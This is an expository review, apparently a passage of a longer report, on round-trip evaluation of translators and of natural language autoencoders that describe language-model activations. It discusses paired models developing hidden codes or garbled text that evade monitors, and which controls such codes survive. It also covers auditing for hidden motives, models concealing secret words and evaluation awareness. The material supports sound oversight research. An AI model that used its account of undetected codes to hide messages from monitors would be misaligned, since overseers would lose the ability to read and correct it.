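So Somers's conclusion was partly about BLEU. Moon and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Aiken and Park in which people rated the translations, much as Somers had wanted. The ratings for round trips and one-way translations were positively correlated.

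### Round trips as a benchmark for language models

Two 2026 benchmarks use language models both to produce the round-trip translations and to judge them. The judge model only compares two English texts, so it doesn't need to handle the language in between.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) sends each text through four languages before returning it to English. One chain runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The judge starts from 100 and takes off 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores 80 or more. *M-GATE* uses one language at a time, and the same model translates in both directions.

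| | Skorobogat and colleagues | *M-GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 200 English texts | 100 English sentences |
| Route | 8 chains of four languages | 29 languages, one at a time |
| Judge | One language model | Average of three language models, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Human standard | User ratings of six model configurations | Three linguists' ratings of 300 round trips |

Scores on both benchmarks drop steeply for languages with little text online. In the chains of well-resourced languages, 97% of Gemini 3 Flash's texts passed, compared with 59% in the two chains with the rarest languages, where the next-best model's pass rate was 32%. In *M-GATE*, the average score across models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. This drop is weak evidence that models weren't passing by leaving the English in place, since that should work as well in Fijian as in German.

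The human checks are weaker than the headline figures suggest. Skorobogat and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They ranked only six items (three models, each with and without extended reasoning), so 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap between neighbours. The comparison also used round trips through single languages instead of the benchmark's four-language chains, and people on the site rate chatbot answers in general, not just translations. The researchers say that their correlations show a direction and shouldn't be used alone as tests.

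In *M-GATE*, the judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' at 0.78, about as well as the linguists agreed with one another (0.71). But the linguists saw only the original English and the English that came back. Their ratings are good evidence that the judge models can tell whether two English sentences mean the same thing, but they don't show whether the Fijian translation was good. *M-GATE* acknowledges that a model's errors in one direction could cancel out its errors in the other.

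Skorobogat and colleagues tried to address this old objection. They wrote 60 extra sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and other features that are supposed to mislead round trips, and found that models ranked much as they had on the main benchmark (the correlations were 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the type of text). They conclude that round trips with current language models largely avoid the classic criticisms. That seems too optimistic, because both rankings come from round trips, and a flaw in round trips generally could affect both in the same way. Their more relevant observation, from reading the outputs, is that when an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, stronger models often carried the awkwardness into the English instead of tidying it up, though the researchers don't report how often.

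### Using a different system for the return

If one system translates in both directions, it can undo its own mistakes on the way back, as Babelfish did with "tit for tat". The obvious remedy is to have a different system translate back.

Moon and colleagues tried eight return systems on the output of 22 English-to-German translators. When they scored the round trips with BLEU, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, depending on the return system. With SBERT, a model that turns each sentence into a vector, it stayed between 0.91 and 0.95. The weakest return system gave the lowest correlation on every measure, but the strongest did not always give the highest. Microsoft's system gave slightly better correlations than Google's, which had the highest translation score of the eight.

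They suspect that some return systems hide errors by restoring the likely original wording. In their example, the outward translation shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and the return translation expands it back to "Kim Jong Un". This can happen without copying, even if the two systems are unrelated, as long as the full name appeared often enough in the return system's training data.

Zhuo and colleagues sent each system's translations back through all the competing systems and averaged the results. They tested this in competitions of three to five neural systems plus two statistical systems that copied unknown words. When each system did its own return translation, they could never identify the copiers from the round-trip scores, and the correlation between predicted and real quality fell to between −0.30 and −0.40. When they averaged across all the systems, they identified both copiers every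 time, and the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.98.

Part of that rise comes from including two very bad systems, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Without the copiers, the cross-check gave correlations of 0.43, 0.81 and 0.52 for three, four and five competitors, compared with 0.17, 0.37 and 0.58 when each system translated its own output back. The cross-check seems useful for catching systems that cheat, but less dependable for ranking honest ones.

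### A back-translator that knows the document

A separate return system doesn't help much if it can already predict what the original should say. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) shows this problem in operator manuals for farm machinery, which one manufacturer publishes in up to 26 languages. An expert who reads only English could in theory check all of them through back-translation. Training the back-translator on the manufacturer's own manuals can seriously undermine this check, although it sounds like a sensible improvement.

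Oksanen trained a small language model on ten manuals and tested it on two others, in 24 languages. The test passages contained 5,332 planted errors, one in each passage. Simple rules then checked whether the error was still visible in the English. (The table leaves out a sixth type, removed conditions, because the rules did not measure it reliably.)

| Planted error | Visible before training | Visible after training |
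|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite word, such as "on" for "off" | 70% | 60% |
| Weakened obligation, such as "should" for "must" | 94% | 30% |
| Removed negation | 85% | 66% |
| All of these | 87% | 67% |

Meanwhile, the usual quality scores went up. The chrF score rose from 50.9 to 70.7, so anyone using it to choose between the two back-translators would have picked the one that hid more errors.

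In one test passage, the Estonian text meant that used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model returned "Used oil must be collected", as in the English manual. Oksanen suggests that the model made such repairs because it had memorised English sentences from the training manuals, many of which reappear in new manuals, and because it had learned that English instructions normally use "must". In 40% of the training pairs whose English text contained this kind of obligation, a faithful translation of the other language's text would not have contained one.

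The results fit both reasons. The trained model hid 71 to 73% of weakened obligations in passages close to the training text. In new text it hid 37 to 49%, up from 3% before training. Longer training hid more of them, and an overtrained version left only 17% visible.

Oksanen also compared some of the back-translations with the correct and altered English by eye, without knowing which model had produced them. The weakened obligation was visible in all nine back-translations from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one. The results come from one small model and one manufacturer, and the errors were artificial, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. For weakened obligations, though, the effect went in the same direction in all 24 languages.

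Training the same model to read both versions and report differences raised its detection rate for these errors from 22% to 90%. On real Finnish translations, however, 19 of the 20 alerts that Oksanen checked were false alarms.

### What back-translation does for users

People who rely on back-translation usually can't read the translation. Oksanen summarises several studies of such users. In one, with 52 users, seeing a back-translation made people more confident but didn't improve their translations. In another, with physicians, back-translation exposed a critical error in the instructions for a high-risk medicine more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

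A third study had English speakers decide whether Spanish translations were fit to share. Of the four kinds of help tested, back-translation improved their decisions the most. It also led to less over-reliance than a language model's explanations did (7.2% compared with 13.3%). In a pilot study, users trusted fluent but wrong output more than clumsy output, which gives some support to the US National Weather Service's preference for literal back-translations.

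These studies all used general-purpose translators. Nobody has tested users with a back-translator like the one trained on the farm manuals. Presumably it would also make users more confident, but their confidence would be less justified.

### What carries over to agent protocols

The warnings from this research apply more readily to translators of agent-invented languages than the encouraging correlations do. Most of the translators in these studies learned from parallel text, and the rest from large amounts of real writing in both languages. They make plenty of mistakes, but researchers didn't have to worry that one had consistently swapped "circle" and "square". A correlation of 0.9 therefore describes how well round trips detect ordinary errors in translators whose vocabulary is basically right, whereas a translator that learned a protocol without any paired examples may have learned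 the wrong meanings for its words.

The researchers could calculate their correlations because they had reference translations or human ratings. Without either, a tester can't tell whether a protocol is more like English to Kazakh, where round-trip scores ranked systems almost perfectly, or English to Chinese, where they were nearly useless.

The back-translator is an even bigger problem. Someone checking a German translation can choose between Google, Microsoft and several others. A protocol usually has one back-translator, which learned alongside the forward translator and may be part of the same network. The agents in the photograph games mostly repeated strings from training, so their back-translator would nearly always be working on familiar material, where Oksanen's model masked the most errors. Training several back-translators separately would allow a cross-check, but if they all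 learn from the same messages and captions, they may well make the same mistakes.

Comparing by meaning only partly carries over to languages invented by agents. A reverse trip starts and ends in English, so a tester can compare the two texts with BERTScore or a panel of judge models, without anyone who can read the protocol. On a trip that starts from an agent's message, the tester has two strings of symbols and no general model of what they mean, and the nearest substitute for such a model is the listening agent.

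The difference between whole systems and single sentences probably applies to protocols too. A round-trip average over thousands of messages might help a builder choose between two translators, but it would be much less useful to someone who has intercepted one message and wants to know what it means.

Someone monitoring agents is also in a worse position than the physicians. A physician knows what the English instructions are supposed to say and can spot a dangerous change when they are translated back. The person monitoring agents starts with a message they can't read, and the round trip produces another message they can't read. They are in the physician's position only when they write to the agents in English and have the message translated back before sending it.

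## Evidence from systems that describe a model's activations in English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns from round trips. One model describes a language model's activation in English, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both when the result is close to the original. Activations, like invented protocols, have no existing English translations to learn from, so NLAs are the best available evidence of what happens to the English when researchers train two translators hard to recover the original.

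An activation differs from a message, though, because no agent sends it to another and no listener has learned to interpret it, although later layers of the same network do use it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* treats the activation as the target of a referential game, like the giraffe photo, and the English description as the message. NLAs also have two advantages over a translator for a protocol. Both of their models start as copies of the network that produced the activations, so they can already use English. Researchers also know the network's input text, so they can check many of the statements in a description. If the English descriptions are wrong even under these conditions, translations of a protocol could easily be wrong too.

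### Two copies of one model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The verbalizer, which corresponds to the forward translator F, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted where the vector for one word would normally go. The reconstructor, which corresponds to the back-translator G, is another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector.

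Plain copies are a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in that position and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to summarize the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so they are educated guesses about the activations.

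The next stage doesn't need summaries. The verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, the reconstructor turns z into a vector G(z), and training reduces the squared distance between that vector and h:

Loss = E[ ‖h − G(z)‖² ]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small error. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote after the first stage.

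The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − Loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Training on summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

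The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Unlike back-translation training, NLA training directly rewards the verbalizer for writing text that the reconstructor can decode, which should make hidden codes more likely. In early runs without the summaries, some NLAs came to write garbled text while their FVE rose. This is probably the clearest sign so far that the problem CycleGAN had with maps can also arise in text. With the summaries and the penalty, the text stayed readable, and rewriting tests found little evidence of a hidden code.

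### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information an activation ought to contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three, at about 0.61, but did best on four of the five tasks. The comparison is confounded because the underlying models differ, but it is still a reason not to rank NLAs by reconstruction alone.

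Other researchers have also found that the descriptions carry information. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model only the description and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. With the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the judge was right 97 to 99% of the time. Chalnev (2026) independently developed much the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and found that 95.7% of reconstructed activations were closer to their own original than to 999 others. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

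In one of Chalnev's examples, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the description had Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects were wrong, but a description of a woman giving away countable objects is still specific enough to find the right activation among a thousand.

The Claude NLAs make similar mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the source text.

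| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a particular Korean king | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular phrase | 24% |

Most false claims were related to the text. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real collection of such records that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

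More training doesn't seem to solve the problem of false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three smaller models, an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. In Anthropic's released NLAs for open models, the text didn't support 76 to 93% of the claims that the judge could check.

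Useful information can also disappear during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several kinds of information in descriptions of the activations of a small model, Qwen3-8B. The descriptions got better at conveying every kind over the first 100 training steps. After that, they got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model solved a maths problem, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbalizer replaced this information with details that help reconstruction more. A tester who used the round-trip score to decide when to stop training would have stopped too late to keep it.

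### From a rabbit to a mouse

Researchers can't replay an activation to a listener, but they can change it and see what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already selected a rhyme.

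The researchers edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one resulting vector from the other:

Δ = G(edited description) − G(original description)

They then added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the end of the first line. This worked about half the time, and the model ended the couplet on "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

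If the NLA had a private dictionary in which "rabbit" stood for something else, as "punk" once stood for "child", swapping the English words should not have produced a poem about a mouse. So the reconstructor treats at least these words much as an English speaker would, which a round-trip score can't show. The test doesn't cover words that the researchers didn't edit, and the edits worked only half the time. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, which is closer to replaying a returned message, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 didn't change. The same replacement did work in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes.

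A second experiment removed the suspicion that the method simply makes the model more likely to use whatever word the researchers typed in. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. (The original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.)

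They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the difference vector carries the content of the edit and the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation represents a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer. The weaker reading seems right, though a result of this kind would still rule out many wrong dictionaries.

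### Training that starts from false descriptions

Claude's summaries were guesses, so researchers tested how much the finished descriptions depend on them. They trained NLAs for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed only what Claude wrote for the first stage.

In the mildest version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but joint training removed it from all descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same every time can't help identify an activation, and it takes space in a description limited to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Claude instead expressed a love of Carthage in all its summaries, training removed nearly all of that too.

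In the most revealing version, Claude had to identify the important features of a text and then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. A control NLA started from ordinary summaries. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many claims in the descriptions of 1,000 new texts were plausible, meaning true of the text.

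| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor read Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs had nearly equal final round-trip scores, 0.70 and 0.68, although one made plausible claims about eleven times as often as the other. A tester who saw only the scores would have no good reason to prefer either. This is close to a practical demonstration of the permutation argument, but one NLA is nearly always wrong and the other is usually wrong. No one has yet shown a mostly truthful NLA and a mostly false one with the same score.

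The first row of the table is more encouraging because, before joint training, the reconstructor could use true summaries much more easily than false ones. That gap nearly vanished once the verbalizer and reconstructor were trained together and could adapt to each other, which suggests that joint training removes much of the link between a good score and true text.

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words matter a great deal. *Some observations about NLA explanations* tested this on the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B, whose descriptions usually have three paragraphs, the last of them about the final word. Removing the first two paragraphs hardly affected reconstruction, while removing the last one made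 it much worse. An NLA trained to write only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

The other explanation is that the false claims are informative. Claude's falsehoods were related to the text, so the reconstructor may have learned which kinds of falsehood go with which kinds of text. This would also explain why training deleted the constant sentence about Carthage but kept false claims that varied with the text. Both explanations could be right, but the first has more direct evidence.

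The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Even the control did much worse on truth than the Opus 4.6 NLA, even though the control had a higher FVE. A larger model might recover better from a false start, but the experiment didn't include one. Plausibility refers only to the text, so the judge's ratings don't show whether a description was true of the model's internal processing.

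### Quoting the text

If the last few words are that important, an NLA could do well by copying them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that quoted the source text, but they point out that an NLA can't copy all of it because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the texts are longer. Bazzani and Mossing's measurements suggest that this limit protects against copying less than it seems to.

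The standard NLA reads the activation at a single position in the text. A variant reads the activations at 12 consecutive positions and reconstructs only the last one. On average, the variant's descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied word for word from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Since 11.2 is close to 12, the variant may have been copying almost all the text at the positions it read.

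To test how much such copying could achieve, they trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the variant. A verbalizer that only quoted those 12 tokens could therefore get about four fifths of the variant's score.

Bazzani and Mossing don't think this is currently a major issue, because the variant did at least as well as the standard NLA on most of their tests of usefulness. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful tool. Quotation is also easier to spot than a hidden code, since anyone with the source text can search for the quoted words. But quotation makes the round-trip score weaker evidence about the rest of the description. If a quotation accounts for most of the score, the sentence next to it about what the model is planning could be wrong without lowering the score much.

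A quick follow-up to the experiment with false summaries supports the same conclusion. One of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens instead of describing anything. It was bad at exact quotation, but after joint training it reached an FVE of 0.67 by writing loose imitations of the source. For a passage by Aristophanes about learning from enemies, it wrote about friendship in a similar tone and got the last phrase right.

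Quotation can make a tool seem better at interpreting activations than it is. Activation oracles are related models that answer questions about activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle infers the nearby text and paraphrases it instead of reading anything deeper.

### Flow-NLA and the limits of a single guess

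Lek and colleagues argue that the reward causes part of the problem. The standard reconstructor must output a single vector, so the verbalizer gets no reward for including some true and useful information.

Suppose an activation can point north, east, south or west, with equal probability, and the description narrows it down to east or west. If the reconstructor guesses east, its squared error is 0 when it is right and 4 when the activation points west, which averages 2. Without the description, guessing east gives errors of 0, 2, 4 and 2 for the four directions, and the average is again 2. The description has halved the possibilities without improving the score. In general, the lowest average error that the reconstructor can achieve is

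2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the description, because opposite directions cancel out. A tester who scores a continuous protocol by the distance between vectors will miss the same kind of information.

Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. Leaving aside a fixed rescaling, the noisy copy is

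x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise. The reconstructor has to estimate the noise, which amounts to estimating h. Suppose the activation points east and the noisy copy points roughly north-east. From the copy alone, north and east look about equally likely, but a description that allows only east or west rules out north. The description now improves the estimate, so the verbalizer gets credit for it.

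The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂‖² ] dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, where x is almost pure noise, to 8, where x is almost pure activation. Up to a term that doesn't depend on the description, R is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the true activation. In the compass example, the description raises the best achievable reward by about 0.69 on average, which is the natural logarithm of 2, as expected for information that halves the possibilities.

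Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models. "Unsupported claims" in the table includes claims that the text contradicts.

| Model | Method | Questions about the text answered correctly | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
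| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The descriptions were about as informative as before, with fewer unsupported claims and fewer defects. On a separate test of predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly worse for two of the models and better for the third. The gain in accuracy comes mostly from avoiding the increase in unsupported claims that standard training caused. Flow-NLA kept the share of such claims near or below its level after the first stage.

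Still, well over half of the claims were unsupported. The new reward gives credit for more kinds of information, but a false claim can still earn credit if it narrows down the activation. Language models did all the judging. Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to compare the descriptions with the source text and directly reward accurate claims. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss elsewhere. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. The approach also requires the source text and can't check claims that the text doesn't settle.

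### Useful hints, unreliable claims

An NLA can be wrong about most details and still be worth using if someone checks what it suggests. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one case before anything in the prompt hinted at it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some.

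More systematic tests also support this use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which an automated auditor investigates a model trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They applied an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most models.

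Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that the descriptions do more than repeat the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone, so the text contained the information, but Qwen couldn't report it without the descriptions.

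Anthropic advises readers to look for themes rather than rely on single claims, and to confirm findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice helps least with the kind of question that makes people want to read activations, such as whether a model is hiding a goal. Researchers can confirm a hunch about Russian by searching the training data, but they have no comparable check for a hidden goal.

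Their objection applies to a striking result from Anthropic. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that only encoded how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern. The NLA's descriptions clearly reflect some real difference between tests and ordinary use, but whether the model believes it is being tested, as they say, remains unconfirmed.

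The objection seems right about individual claims, but it matters less when an auditor uses the descriptions to find hypotheses. A wrong hint wastes some of the auditor's time, and even a method that fails in 85% of audits can be worth running if the alternatives fail in 97%. The objection matters more when someone has to act on a single description and can't check it, as would most people hoping to read an intercepted agent message.

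The absence of a hint is even harder to interpret. Chalnev gave a model simple sums with two-digit answers and took the activation just before it answered. None of the verbalizer's 50 descriptions contained the right answer, yet a simple classifier trained on activations from the same position identified the answer's first digit every time. The descriptions left out information that was in the activations, so a description that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence that there is none.

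## Controls for copying, hidden codes and false statements

Two translators trained together can pass a round-trip test in several ways without translating correctly. A tester can expose most of these by changing the English before the second translator converts it back, or by comparing the English with something neither translator controls.

No single control is enough. The table lists four forward translators for the game with four cards, where the speaker sends "a" for the red circle and "b" for the red square. In this example, each translator has a back-translator that returns every message intact, so all four get a perfect score for message recovery. "Yes" means that the control would expose the fault. The separate back-translator learned from people's descriptions of the cards.

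| Fault | English for the red circle | Search for copied symbols | Paraphrase | Separate back-translator | Change one claim | Check against the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | "a" | Yes | No | Yes | No claim to change | No claim to check |
| Hidden code | "It's red" ("It is red" for the square) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Swapped shapes | "A red square" | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
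| False addition that the back-translator ignores | "A red circle beside a dog" | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Rebuilding programs from descriptions

Round trips are convenient to study in computer code, because a tester can run the returned program and see what it does. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had a language model describe a piece of code in English, then had the same model rewrite the code from the description alone. They scored the new code with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. Code that does the same job passes even if hardly a line matches the original. Scoring by unit tests is much like listener agreement and has a similar weakness, since the tests miss any difference in behaviour that they don't cover.

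On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the best of seven models passed the tests in 40.2% of round trips. It passed in only about 10% when the researchers replaced its descriptions with "TODO: Implement.", so its descriptions clearly helped. The weakest model passed in 8.3% with its own descriptions and slightly more often without them. Across the seven models, round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with scores on the same problems when people had written the descriptions. The method therefore seems good at ranking models, though the correlation doesn't show that any particular description is accurate.

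A tester can adapt the "TODO" control by giving the back-translator the words "a photo" instead of the translation. If the listener does as well with the resulting message as with one produced from the translation, the translation contributed nothing to the listener's performance.

### Searching for copied symbols

Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could recite the code instead of describing it, then copy it back for a perfect score. They consider this unlikely in ordinary models, but warn that it could arise if training rewarded success on the round trip. They limited descriptions to 128 characters. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) instead compares each description's length with the code's, which exposes a verbatim copy. Neither approach helps much with agent messages, because a six-symbol message is shorter than most captions, so the tester has to search the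 English translation for the agents' symbols.

Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) used a filter of this kind in *The Communication Bottleneck*. They had one language model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem and another recover the expression from the word problem alone. A set of rules rejected any word problem that contained mathematical notation. Only 20% of the smallest model's word problems passed, while all of those from the four strongest models did. The researchers counted every rejected text as a failed round trip. If they had dropped the rejected texts instead, a model that copied all the hard expressions would have been scored only on the easy ones.

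The filter misses a simple cipher. If the forward translator F writes "apple" for s44 and "river" for s53, none of the original symbols appear in the English, but F still hasn't translated anything. A filter can also wrongly flag good translations when the agents are language models. For example, the "12" in "@L12gA" meant 12 seconds, and a good translation should keep it.

### Paraphrasing and shuffling the English

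To look for a hidden code, the tester gives the English to a model that took no part in the training and cannot see the original message. This model should reword the text as much as possible while keeping every claim. The back-translator G then translates the reworded text, and the tester compares the result with that of the ordinary round trip. In the card example, the model might write "The card is red" for both red cards, which removes the apostrophe code and cuts message recovery from 100% to 50%.

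Most of the evidence on this control comes from NLAs, the paired models that describe an activation and rebuild it from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, reordered the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims lowered the score substantially, as did compressing the description to two or three sentences. The researchers reasonably don't treat this as clear evidence of a hidden code, because both of these rewrites delete information. For the same reason, these two tests can't rule a code out. The researchers think a code would probably develop with enough training.

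In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tried a wider range of changes on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below are adjusted so that a description of an unrelated activation gets zero.

| Change to the description | Share of the reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
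| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The score depended mostly on the content words, which is what one would hope for if the pair was using ordinary English.

The result for shuffled words is harder to interpret. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October 2026, Denamganaï also found that shuffling did more damage than paraphrasing. On a scale where 100% is the damage from substituting another activation's description, the typical paraphrase did 2.1% and shuffling did 15.2%. Denamganaï concludes that whatever private convention the pair shares concerns word order. But ordinary English depends on word order too ("the dog chased the man"), so the damage could be due to lost grammar. Shuffling can detect a code in word order but can't distinguish it from syntax. Reordering whole sentences or bullet points is probably a better test, as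 long as each makes sense on its own.

Most paraphrases did very little damage, although Denamganaï had expected a lot because partners who train together often develop private conventions. However, 5% of them caused a loss of more than a quarter of the distance to another activation's description, and a reader couldn't tell from the text which ones would do so. Paraphrases by the outside model also did somewhat more damage than word changes suggested by the NLA itself, even when the amount of rewording was the same. The NLA's descriptions may therefore still rely slightly on private conventions. The outside model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it could share some of these conventions with the NLA.

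A translator can pass this test even if its English is false, because a false sentence can be paraphrased as easily as a true one. If F turns the zebra message into a sentence about elephants, a paraphraser might write "Elephants are crossing a grassy meadow", and G could still return the zebra message. The test shows only that G relies on what the words mean rather than on their exact form.

Some codes also survive a good paraphrase. For example, F could add a table to its description whenever the message starts with s44 and a chair whenever it starts with s55, and a careful paraphraser would keep the table or chair.

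### Bringing in another back-translator

A back-translator trained separately from F won't have learned how F uses the furniture. Dingeto tested this kind of control in a small artificial setting. Each story followed a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so the true content was known exactly. In all five runs with ordinary NLA training, the translator and back-translator came to rely on false words. One story had Mia in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. The description still scored 0.94 out of 1, and changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score.

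Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. Changing the words in these codes affected the score in 53 to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8 to 23% with the new one. The new reconstructor still responded to true claims, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weaker reconstructor. A paraphrase test would probably have missed this code, since most paraphrases of "market" still refer to a market.

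NLAs for real language models provide weaker evidence. Denamganaï summarises an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for a different model. The switch made reconstruction worse by an amount equal to roughly 20 to 60% of the improvement from joint training. Some of this loss may come from private conventions, and some from differences between the two models.

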